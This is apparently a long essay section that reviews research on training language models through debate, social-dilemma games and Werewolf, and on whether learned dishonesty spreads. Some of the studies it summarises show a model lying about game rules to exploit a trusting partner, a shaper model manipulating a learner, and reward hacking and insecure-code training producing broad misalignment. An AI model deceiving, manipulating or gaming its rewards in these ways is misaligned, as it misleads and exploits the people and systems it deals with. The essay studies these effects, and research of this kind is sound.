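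In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with reading-comprehension questions about short stories. The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could read the whole story. The judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages of the story they quoted. Each debater made an opening case and then replied to the other's. In one debate, a copy claimed that a family was travelling to make money, and quoted the grandfather's boast about his hundred million dollars. The other copy replied that he was airing a personal grievance, so the quote didn't show why the family was travelling.

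The model first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then trained in self-play. For a given point in a debate, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from each and recorded the judge's final confidence in that side, $r_0$ for one speech and $r_1$ for the other. They then trained the model to prefer the first speech with probability

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,(r_0 - r_1)\big)$$

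where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability and $\gamma$ is a constant that sets how strongly a difference in confidence counts. If the judge ends up 70% confident after the first speech and 50% after the second, and $\gamma$ is 5, the target is about 0.73. The correct answer to the question doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. The model learned only to win.

The judge nevertheless became 4 percentage points more accurate when it judged debates between trained copies of the model. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a model to persuade the judge on its own, arguing for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. As that model became more persuasive, the judge didn't become more accurate. A lone persuader also benefits when the judge tends to agree with whoever is talking. GPT-4-Turbo sided with the lone persuader 72% of the time before the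 researchers fine-tuned it on human judgments to correct this.

Much of debate's benefit came from showing the judge both sides. When the judge read two one-sided cases next to each other, written by persuaders who couldn't see each other's arguments, it was nearly as accurate as it was with debate. But more training for those persuaders still didn't help. Practice at winning made the judge more accurate only when the debaters could answer each other.

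El and Zou's customers also saw two competing pitches, so competition alone doesn't keep a model honest. The sellers couldn't respond to each other, and the customers never saw the original product description. In the debates, by contrast, the opponent had the full text and a motive to point out any invented plot detail.

Even a small chance of exposure can make embellishing less effective than honesty. Suppose an honest pitch makes a sale half the time, while an embellished one makes a sale 56% of the time if nobody exposes it and never if somebody does. If the chance of exposure is $q$, embellishing succeeds with probability $0.56(1-q)$, which falls below 0.5 once $q$ passes about 11%. For El and Zou's simulated customers, $q$ was zero. For the people in the political conversations, it seems to have been close to zero, because they rarely sensed when claims were wrong. In a debate, the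 opponent is rewarded for raising $q$.

Occasional checks could therefore be enough when the gain from embellishing is small. They would not deter the accused werewolf, who loses everything by telling the truth and so has nothing to fear from exposure. They would also miss the feigned interest in books, which involved no false statement. A negotiator could discourage that tactic only by penalising it directly, for instance by refusing to treat abandoned demands as concessions.

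Debate training improved the judge's verdicts, but it doesn't make the debaters themselves honest. One side always has to defend the wrong answer, which makes debate more like Werewolf than like selling, and the model practises that side as often as the other. A company that used the trained debater as a sales assistant would remove the opponent, which was the reason that practice at winning led to better verdicts. Arnesen and colleagues' results for a persuader with no opponent are a closer guide to that case.

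## What training on social dilemmas has changed

The standard way of training language models on social dilemmas has taught them to take as much as they can. This happened even though, in theory, rewarding a model for its own score over many rounds could teach it to be reliable, because its partner can stop cooperating. Researchers have got better results by changing the training rule, the reward or the partners.

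### How models behave before training

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models for CoopEval and instructed them to maximise their own points. The models mostly defected in one-off games, but GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The table shows how much different arrangements helped. A score of 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

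| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 |
| Repeated game with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, whose record is visible | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with the records of its past partners too | 0.23 |
| Mediator who can choose moves for the players | 0.70 |
| Contract with payments between players | 0.80 |

Each repeated game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used, grim trigger (cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting) can sustain cooperation whenever that chance is above 50%, so the models had good reason to cooperate. They often did when they kept the same partner. When partners change, cooperation can survive only if players reward cooperation and punish defection based on each other's records. The models punished defection, defecting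 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had just defected. But they did not reward cooperation, and cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common. The average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in one-off games but rose from 0.59 to 0.99 in repeated games with the same partner. Competition can thus favour cooperation when enough competitors already reciprocate.

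Another arrangement lets players inspect each other's plans. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had a model write programs to play for it, and each program could read its opponent's code. When they told the model to deceive its opponent where that would help, its programs did not score much better than their opponents.

All these arrangements leave the model unchanged. Tewolde and colleagues prefer them partly because training a model to be cooperative works only if its developer or user wants a cooperative model. Many developers will want one that gets good results for its owner.

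### Training each player on its own score

Piche and colleagues tested what happens in that case, using three games of ten rounds each. The first was the prisoner's dilemma with its usual payoffs. They called the moves A and B and never named the game, so models couldn't just recall what they had read about it.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages. Each player values each type of item at either 1 or 10 points apiece, and both can see all the values. The players state how many of each type they want, and if together they ask for more of a type than there is, they split it in proportion to their demands. Both do best over time if each takes what it values more, but in any single round a player gains by demanding everything.

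The third was Trust-and-Split, the game of coins and rock-paper-scissors hands described at the start. It adds private information, so players have to talk to find out who values the coins more.

In the first experiments, each model played against itself, and each player's reward was its own payoffs. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma they started out partly cooperative and drifted towards defection. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then fell back to it.

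The players that training had made greedy in Trust-and-Split were mostly honest. They told each other their real hands, then demanded all the coins anyway. They had nothing to gain by lying, because a partner that always demands everything will do so whatever hand they report.

Piche and colleagues next trained Qwen-2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger and more trusting open model from OpenAI, whose weights they kept fixed. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large one's expense, and the gap kept growing. It did this partly by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it persuaded GPT-OSS-120B to ask for fewer coins by claiming that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to the small model.

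The same kind of reward made the model greedy but honest against a copy of itself, and made it lie to a fixed, trusting opponent, as we would expect from the earlier argument about listeners who learn. Here the model had to write its own lies and get another model to believe them. Each run took only about 56 hours on a single graphics processor.

But GPT-OSS-120B was an easy victim. The researchers ran it with low reasoning effort, and it reasoned about the arithmetic instead of whether its partner might be lying. The correct rule was in its instructions, so a model that thought for longer might well have noticed the lie. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also with low reasoning effort, had the same result after about 150 steps. Piche and colleagues say that the trained model "sometimes" misstated the rule, so it is unclear how much of its gain came from lying and how much from demanding more.

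These results seem to conflict with the simulation in CoopEval, where competition increased cooperation. The results probably differ because the models behaved differently at the start. In the simulation, models that already reciprocated with a steady partner became more common. The smaller models that Piche and colleagues trained were somewhat cooperative at first, but if they didn't reliably punish defection, each copy could gain by defecting against the other.

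### Training a model to reciprocate

To get a different outcome, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which some of them had earlier helped to develop for small neural networks. Ordinary training strengthens or weakens each move according to its advantage, meaning how much better the player did from then on than in other playthroughs. Advantage Alignment adds a second term. For player 1 in round $t$, the credit for a move becomes

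$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

where $A^1_t$ is player 1's own advantage in round $t$ and $A^2_t$ is the partner's. The discount $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes older rounds count for less, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term.

The sum at the end is positive if player 1 has been doing well lately and negative if player 1 has been doing badly. The extra term reinforces moves that help the partner when the sum is positive and moves that hurt the partner when it is negative.

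Suppose player 1 cooperates in round three of the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating costs it something, so its own advantage is −1, and helps the partner, whose advantage is +2. Take the settings that Piche and colleagues used for this game, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. If player 1 had an advantage of +1 in each of the first two rounds, the sum is $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$, and the credit is

$$-1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 2 \times 1.71 \approx 0.54$$

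Training therefore makes cooperation more likely after a start like this one. If player 1's advantage had been −1 in both earlier rounds, the extra term would change sign and the credit would be about −2.54, so training would make cooperation less likely. Ordinary training would give a credit of −1 in both cases and discourage cooperation whatever the partner had done.

The extra term is based on the assumption that the partner chooses a move more often the more reward it brings. If player 1 is generous after rounds in which it did well and harsh after rounds in which it did badly, the partner gets the most reward by treating player 1 well. Player 1 therefore rewards and punishes to change what the partner does, not out of altruism.

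Setting $\beta$, the strength of the term, to zero gives ordinary training. If $\beta$ is too large, a model can earn credit by doing badly itself and then hurting its partner, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Piche and colleagues therefore chose the smallest value that reliably moved each game away from greedy play.

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B this way eight times with different random seeds, then paired the trained models with various partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained models cooperated with themselves and with players that always cooperate. Against a player that always defects, they lost the first round and then defected too. The table gives average points per round in the other two games. "Reciprocator" means a model trained with Advantage Alignment. The cooperators and greedy players were scripted in Split No-Comm but were trained models in Trust-and-Split.

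| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two reciprocators | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Reciprocator against cooperator | 134.0 to 102.7 | 44.9 to 37.1 |
| Reciprocator against greedy player | 82.0 to 86.5 | 26.2 to 30.0 |
| Cooperator against greedy player | 68.3 to 141.7 | 17.5 to 50.6 |

Reciprocators did much better together than greedy players did, and they lost little to a greedy player. They were less fair to cooperators. In Split No-Comm, full cooperation would earn each player about 128 points. A cooperator paired with a reciprocator earned about 25 points less than that, while the reciprocator gained only about 6. The models had learned to treat a partner well if it could punish them, and to take advantage of one that never did. A customer who trusts a sales assistant and never checks its claims is more like the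 partner that never punishes.

It is unclear whether reciprocators also lied to cooperators in Trust-and-Split. The published results cover payoffs and demands but not whether messages were true, so the reciprocators' advantage there could come from demanding too many coins, making false claims about their hands, or both.

Some runs also failed, which the averages don't show. In Trust-and-Split, the models learned to cooperate in six of the eight runs and ended up playing greedily in the other two. If those two earned the usual greedy score of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. In the failed runs, the models' writing gradually deteriorated until it no longer followed the required format. When the researchers tried the same settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down in a similar way. They say their results with Advantage Alignment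 are limited to the Qwen-2.5 family.

When the method worked, it also protected the model from exploitation. Piche and colleagues froze a reciprocator and trained a new model against it with ordinary rewards, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The new model couldn't find a profitable way to cheat and learned to cooperate instead. A reciprocator might improve the behaviour of other models that train against it, even if their developers care only about winning.

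A prompt wasn't enough to get this behaviour. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but failed to sustain cooperation in the two games about dividing items. Piche and colleagues trained on a fixed number of rounds, which in theory gives players a reason to defect near the end, but they found no difference when they varied the length.

The method requires the developer to know the partner's payoffs during training, because the formula includes the partner's advantage. That is easy if both players are copies of one model in a game with known rules, but much harder if the partner is a person or another company's model, whose goals the developer can only guess. The model no longer needs this information after training.

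### Rewarding the total, or obedience to a rule

A simpler way to get cooperation is to reward each player for the two players' combined payoffs. Piche and colleagues tried this in Trust-and-Split, and it produced the cooperators in the table above. When paired with each other, the cooperators earned 49.9 points each, which is almost the maximum and more than the reciprocators earned. But against a greedy player they earned only 17.5 points to its 50.6, less than they would have earned by being greedy too.

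In the prisoner's dilemma, a player rewarded for the two players' total score should cooperate whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, the total is 6 points when the player cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the partner defects, the total is 5 when the player cooperates and 2 when it defects. The player has no reason to punish a partner that defects, because punishment lowers the total in the short run.

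According to *MoralReason* (2025), a later paper on moral reasoning in language models, Tennant and colleagues trained models on games with several rewards, some utilitarian and some deontological. A utilitarian reward depends on how well everyone does, like the combined payoff above, while a deontological reward depends on whether the player followed a rule, regardless of the consequences.

Penalising a player for breaking a rule can make it less naive than a utilitarian reward, which is based on both players' total points. Suppose the rule forbids defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, and a player who breaks it loses 3 points. Against a partner who keeps cooperating, defecting now earns $5 - 3 = 2$ points and cooperating earns 3, so the player cooperates. Against a partner who keeps defecting, the rule doesn't apply, and the player can defect for 1 point instead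 of cooperating for 0. A utilitarian reward would have it keep cooperating. This may partly explain why *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which summarises research on moral training, warns that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but may also leave models more open to exploitation.

*MoralReason* reports that the models Tennant and colleagues trained carried their moral behaviour over to similar games, but questions how much this shows, because the training was long and the test games closely resembled the training games. In any game with two players and two options, a model that has learned a principle about fairness could give the same answers as one that has learned to pick the move that looks like "cooperate". Telling them apart would take a game in which the fair move doesn't look like "cooperate".

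Developers can also teach such preferences by example. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on choices calculated from a formula. The formula counted only the player's own payoff for the "rational" version and added a moral term for the "moral" version. A fairly small set of examples changed the model's behaviour substantially, though both versions sometimes chose moves that didn't fit their stated beliefs about the other player.

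In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The rational version often offered an equal split, which was consistent with its stated beliefs about the other player. A purely self-interested model can therefore make a fair offer, and someone who looked only at the offers could easily mistake it for the moral version.

### Varying the partners and the tasks

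The methods so far change what a model is rewarded for. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, kept the reward selfish and changed the partners instead. Its players were small recurrent networks, far simpler than language models, and they played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 1 point, and if both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1.

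Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple players that cooperated with random probabilities, which depended on the previous round. Nobody told the networks which kind of partner they were facing, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the random players, or kept them but told the networks who they were playing, the networks learned to defect.

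Weis and colleagues explain this in three steps, which they tested separately. With so many possible partners, a network has to work out during the game how the current one responds and adjust its play. But this adjustment leaves it open to extortion, in which its partner makes cooperating worthwhile but keeps most of the benefit.

For example, suppose an extorter always defects after you defect and cooperates 70% of the time after you cooperate. If you always cooperate, you average $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4$ points a round. If you always defect, you soon earn nothing. Your best response is to keep cooperating, even though the extorter then averages 1.3 points.

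In the second step, a new network trained against a frozen, adaptable one and learned a strategy of this general kind. In the third, the researchers had two extorters play each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more during the game, and further training strengthened this change until both were cooperating. With one of the two training methods, however, some pairs later went back to defecting.

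The two players cooperate here, but each would exploit the other if it could, so it would be wrong to say these networks have learned goodwill. Their cooperation may still be useful because both benefit from it.

Weis and colleagues argue that the approach should scale to language models, which already adapt to what happens within a conversation, but they didn't test one. Piche and colleagues varied their models' partners somewhat by drawing on past copies, but every run without the extra term from Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play. Past copies of one model probably behave much alike, whereas some of the random players would have rewarded cooperation and punished defection. Training a language model against a similarly wide range of partners would be informative.

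Another option is to vary the task. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which both players receive the same reward. Neither player can gain by cheating the other, but they can still fail because each has learned a different convention.

In the simplest example, two players, red and blue, must reach different green squares on a grid. Players that train only with copies of themselves might learn that red always goes up and blue always goes down, and then collide with a partner who learned the reverse. Training with varied partners solves this on the original grid, but the resulting players fail when the squares move.

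Jha and colleagues instead trained a player only with itself and moved the starting positions and squares in every game. The player scored 0.931 on a layout it had never seen, with partners from separate training runs. A player that responded perfectly would have scored 0.955. They then generated a vast number of kitchens for Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and tested the resulting players with people. These players earned higher cooperation scores than players trained with a varied set of partners in a single kitchen, and people rated them better to work with than every alternative.

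This suggests that constantly changing the setting could discourage the tricks that copies of a model develop among themselves, such as the villagers in Werewolf repeating each other's speeches, because a private convention would be less likely to keep working. But these players were also small networks, and because they shared a reward, the results don't show that variety would stop a model from cheating when cheating would earn it more reward.

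Smith and colleagues' Concordia contest is the best test of how well language models cooperate in unfamiliar situations. Twenty-five teams wrote code to guide the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and developed that code on a public set of scenarios. The organisers then tested the entries on 14 new scenarios with new partners. In some scenarios, copies of an entry were the majority, which tested whether they kept cooperating when a few outsiders were present. In others, the entry was in the minority and had to adapt to the group's habits.

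Entrants averaged 0.43 on a scale from the worst possible result to the best. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent designed to act rationally. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the public scenarios, so the teams may have fitted their code too closely to those scenarios.

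None of the teams changed the model's weights, and Gemma 2 is an old and fairly small model, so the contest provides little evidence about what training could achieve. It does show that agents can overfit to familiar social situations even without training. Persuasion was the skill that most distinguished the best entrants from the baseline, which supports the earlier point that developers who want cooperative agents will have reasons to make them persuasive.

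### When shaping a partner becomes exploitation

Advantage Alignment is one of a family of methods called opponent shaping, which train a player to consider how its choices will change what the other player learns. Advocates of cooperative training therefore rely on a form of influence. A reciprocator times its generosity and harshness to change its partner's behavior, and a manipulator could be described in much the same way.

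Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained a language model to shape how another learns. Both players were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each gave its move as a single word or letter. One was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, was given a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five games in a row. Its reward was its total score over all five, so it could gain by sacrificing points early if this led the learner to adopt habits that raised the shaper's score later.

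The researchers tried this in four games. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, the player who refuses to swerve does better unless both refuse. In stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. In the fourth game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, they changed the shaper's reward so that it earned most from mutual cooperation. The table gives average points per round.

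| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper and learner |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 and 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 and −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 and 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper's reward changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 and 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply. For a while it cooperated just enough to keep the learner cooperating, then slowly reduced even that. By the end, it was defecting almost all the time while the learner almost always cooperated. When the learner started out less cooperative, the shaper kept cooperating for longer before exploiting it.

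The same method helped both players in stag hunt, where the shaper's and learner's interests aligned. It also raised the learner's score in the altered prisoner's dilemma from 1.00 to 2.86, but in that game the researchers had built the preference for cooperation into the shaper's reward. They also considered rewarding the shaper for the two players' combined payoffs, and found that this favoured an outcome in which the shaper cooperated and the learner defected. Cooperators trained on combined payoffs in Trust-and-Split had the same weakness.

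One way to tell fair influence from exploitation is to ask what the partner could have earned by refusing. A model that trains against a reciprocator earns more by cooperating than by being greedy. The victim in the extortion example also does better by giving in, earning 0.4 points instead of nothing, though the terms are unfair. But Garcia Segura and colleagues' learner earned 0.10 points a round when it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. Incentives can't explain why it kept cooperating. The shaper must have exploited a weakness in how it learned, perhaps that a player that almost always cooperates rarely finds out what defecting would earn.

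This comes close to manipulation as defined earlier, although it involved no false statements. A test only for lies would miss it, and so would a count of how often the learner cooperated, because the shaper had made the learner cooperate unusually often.

Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that models that keep training on their interactions could be vulnerable to this kind of exploitation. A model might be vulnerable even if its weights don't change. Weis and colleagues froze the weights of an adaptable network, and its partner still learned to extort it by exploiting how it adjusted during the game.

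The shaping experiments used one small model and simple games with two options, and the players couldn't talk. Language would let a shaper use promises and threats as well as moves. It would also let the partner ask questions or object, so shaping could become easier or harder.

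## Whether what is learned in a game carries over to other settings

Most of the changes described so far appeared in games or in game-like conversations that researchers set up. The third view of game training is that these changes, good or bad, mostly do not carry over to other settings.

### The licensed liar

Poker players can bluff in a game and still be honest with their families, because the rules allow bluffing and everyone at the table knows it. Language models have read a lot about the difference between settings where deception is accepted and settings where it isn't, and they can often act accordingly. For example, a model can write a con artist's dialogue for a novelist and then give the same person accurate tax advice.

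Game training also makes it easy to learn the boundary between the game and other settings. Whenever a model is rewarded for lying as a werewolf, its prompt contains the rules of Werewolf and its role, so it can learn to lie when it is a werewolf without learning to lie whenever that would help. Both habits earn the same score in training, but the narrower one requires less change because it doesn't alter what the model has already learned about answering people honestly.

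*Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes training a model to play Werewolf, calls deception in such games "a game mechanic" but adds that teaching models to master it raises ethical concerns. The researchers planned to release their model openly, but only for research use.

The argument applies more to propensity than to skill. A model that lies only in Werewolf may still learn more about what listeners will believe, which would help anyone who asked it to write a scam. The evidence on skill also comes from different experiments than the evidence on propensity.

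### Which skills carry over

SPIRAL provides the most detailed evidence that skills learned in a game can carry over to other settings. Liu and colleagues trained several models by self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a trading game, then gave them eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 39.5% to 49.6%. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 25,000 games won by a larger model raised its score only to 39.7%.

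These are base models. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 points, and a model already trained heavily on reasoning gained 1.4. Training Qwen3-4B-Base directly on mathematics raised its score to 46%, and adding the games afterwards raised it to about 48%. The games may therefore mostly teach a base model things it would learn from other training, such as working through a problem before answering.

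Whether the training carried over depended heavily on the opponent. When Qwen3-4B-Base trained on Kuhn poker against itself, its average on the eight tests reached 43.4%. When it trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its average on the tests ended at 33.4%, slightly below where it had started. A model can thus get much better at beating one opponent without improving at other tasks. The same problem may have affected the hidden players in the study by He and colleagues, which improved against their training opponent but not against a new one.

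Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, are more doubtful about training on wins alone. They reran SPIRAL with its published code and tested the model on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems. The trained model scored 45% and the untrained model 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42% to 62%. The 5-point drop is only two problems and could be chance, but a 20-point gain should have been visible.

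Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning reinforces "King beats Queen" just as much as it reinforces listing the possible cases and working out their expected value. Only the second is any use outside poker. They therefore had GPT-4 read some of the games and score the player's reasoning in two ways. The first score, $\varphi$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning uses general principles. The second, $\psi$, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts as the game goes on. The advantage that training uses becomes

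$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{game}} \times \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Suppose a player wins and its advantage, before adjustment, is 0.5. If its reasoning scores 1 for generality and 1 for how well it develops, the advantage rises to 0.7. If it repeats poker lore every turn and scores 0 and −1, the advantage falls to −0.2, and training discourages what it wrote even though it won. The model that Feng and colleagues trained this way scored 60% on AMC-23 and also improved at writing code.

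The researchers applied the method to the same three simple games, with mathematics in mind. In a game of persuasion, the same scoring could reward reasoning that also helps with deception elsewhere. For example, the general principle "People believe a claim more readily when it seems to cost the speaker something" is as useful for committing fraud as for playing a werewolf. A developer who rewarded this kind of reasoning in Werewolf would be trying to make the model's skill at deception carry over.

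Liu and colleagues did test their models on one deception game left out of training. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions to find out. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B-Base beat Gemini-2.0-Flash at this game after different kinds of training, along with its average score on the eight reasoning tests.

| Games used in training | Reasoning tests | Truth and Deception wins |
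|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| Noughts and crosses | 41.3% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn poker | 43.4% | 81.6% |
| Trading game | 40.0% | 82.8% |
| All three | 44.5% | 84.0% |

Most of the model's improvement in the deception game seems to come from general competence, such as following the rules and staying on the subject, rather than from training on bluffing and bargaining. Training only on noughts and crosses, which has no bluffing or conversation, produced almost nine-tenths of the improvement, and an instruction-tuned model that hadn't trained on any of the games won 75.5%. When the three specialist models played each other, the one trained on trading won 56% of its games and the one trained on poker won 45%, so bargaining may have helped a little, but bluffing with cards didn't. The published win rates also don't separate wins by the player who misleads from wins by the player who asks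 questions.

The gains that He and colleagues report on unfamiliar hidden-role games show that some skill can carry over between games with similar rules. Evidence that social skills learned in a game help with ordinary work is weaker, and much of it comes from a company with a commercial interest in the result.

Duffy's start-up, Good Start Labs, trained the open model Qwen3-235B on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. In *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, Duffy (2026) reports improvements of more than 10% on other games, including the word puzzle Wordle and Hanabi, in which players cooperate by giving each other hints about their cards. The model also did better on Tau2, a test of how well AI agents handle customer support, and on an IBM test of industrial maintenance tasks.

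Duffy gives no figures for those last two tests, and he doesn't say how many times the company repeated the training or whether the same amount of practice at something else would have worked as well. Wordle has no other players to persuade or understand, so an improvement there suggests that the model became better at something general, such as keeping track of clues. Every, which published the essay, is an investor in the company. Duffy, whose company supplies the Diplomacy environment, also says that a customer, Arcee, uses the environment to train its Trinity models. Arcee is an American developer of open models, and the largest Trinity model has 400 billion parameters.

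Duffy's explanation is that games reward particular behaviours, and "When you get good at those behaviors, they show up elsewhere." Critics of game training could make the same argument, since Diplomacy rewards well-timed betrayal as well as keeping track of six rivals. A higher score on customer support suggests that the ability to keep track of rivals may carry over, but it doesn't show whether a tendency to betray does.

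### Dishonesty that spreads

The strongest reason to expect a propensity to spread comes from experiments that don't involve games. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models to write code with security flaws and not tell the user. The models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice (recounted in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). One explanation is that training on the flawed code pushes the model towards a generally malicious character, the kind who would write such code.

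Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, studied whether dishonesty spreads in this way. Using a benchmark called MASK, they first asked a model a plain question to establish what it believed, then asked again in a situation that gave it a reason to say something else. In one example, a model told customers that a product was healthy even though it knew the product was under investigation for harmful substances.

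Hu and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary set of instructions and replies. With about one wrong answer for every hundred ordinary examples, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score on one part of the benchmark fell by a quarter, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell by 8%. With larger shares of wrong answers, the models still did about as well at mathematics, coding and general knowledge, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues and Piche and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B, the more susceptible model, on social games.

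Results were less consistent on a second benchmark, which compares a model's private reasoning with its final answer. Qwen's rate of deception was 22% before any of this training, 19% after training on the ordinary data alone, and 23% when 2% of the data was bad. Llama deceived less often with 5% bad data than with none. The main finding holds for one model on one test, which doesn't establish that a small share of bad examples generally makes models dishonest.

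Another of their experiments is closer to a game, because someone else's reaction determined what the model learned. Llama-3.1-8B played a therapist to simulated clients, who rated the conversations, and was then trained on the conversations they rated highest. Some clients favoured unethical replies. The model's rate of deception on the second benchmark was 27.9% with no such clients, 30.5% when they made up a tenth of the clients, and 36.5% when they made up all of them. Rewarding a model for pleasing the listener can therefore make it somewhat less honest elsewhere, though the effect of a small minority of these clients was slight.

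Game training also uses reinforcement learning, whereas most of these experiments taught models to imitate examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues summarise, found a similar spread with reinforcement learning. Models that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, also became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training removed this misalignment in tests that resembled ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

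Reward hacking and lying in Werewolf both earn a high score by means that would be objectionable elsewhere. But the developer and the other players expect lying in Werewolf, whereas a developer who trains a model to write working code doesn't want it to cheat on the tests, and a patient doesn't want a wrong medical answer. The third view depends on whether models learn differently when they have permission.

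### Training with permission

There is good evidence that what carries over depends on how a model interprets its training. Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned. They then trained other models on the same code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models wrote the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests. The model's inferences about its situation seem to have mattered more than the code it wrote.

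Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this observation into a training method. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and remove it when they use the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with "You always speak in Spanish" added to each prompt. Without the instruction, the trained model answered other questions in English and often in capitals.

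Another experiment mixed two kinds of training examples, as one might when training a model both to play games and to help people. Half of the answers were in Spanish and came with the instruction, and the other half were in French and came without it. The trained model answered new questions in French. By analogy, a model should be honest by default if it lies only in training examples that spell out the rules of Werewolf and is honest in all the others.

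The same approach limited emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced later misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking, or harmless but odd opinions about art. The instruction had to describe the behaviour, as one of similar length and style that only mentioned writing code didn't help.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works because it makes the behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change as a whole during training. For the accused werewolf, we can measure how far training has to move the model by the change in its log-odds of lying, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that it lies when accused. If the model lies 5% of the time before training and 99% after, its log-odds rise by about 7.5. If the rules of the game had already led it to lie 95%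 of the time, they rise by only about 1.7. That is less than a quarter of the change, so less of it can spill over into other situations.

This calculation covers only whether the model lies. Training would still reward it for choosing lies that people believe, a skill it doesn't get in advance from the rules of Werewolf. So permission to lie might limit the spread of dishonesty while the model still gets better at deceiving.

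A model trained with permission to misbehave can also keep narrower bad habits. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction. The models didn't become broadly malicious, but they still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. A model trained on Werewolf might likewise keep dodging awkward questions without becoming broadly malicious. That would be consistent with the shift from falsehoods to evasions in He and colleagues' sales conversations, though the werewolf role may not have caused that shift.

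Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues cut misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models. In effect, the instruction made reward hacking more like a permitted move in a game.

### Where the permission ends

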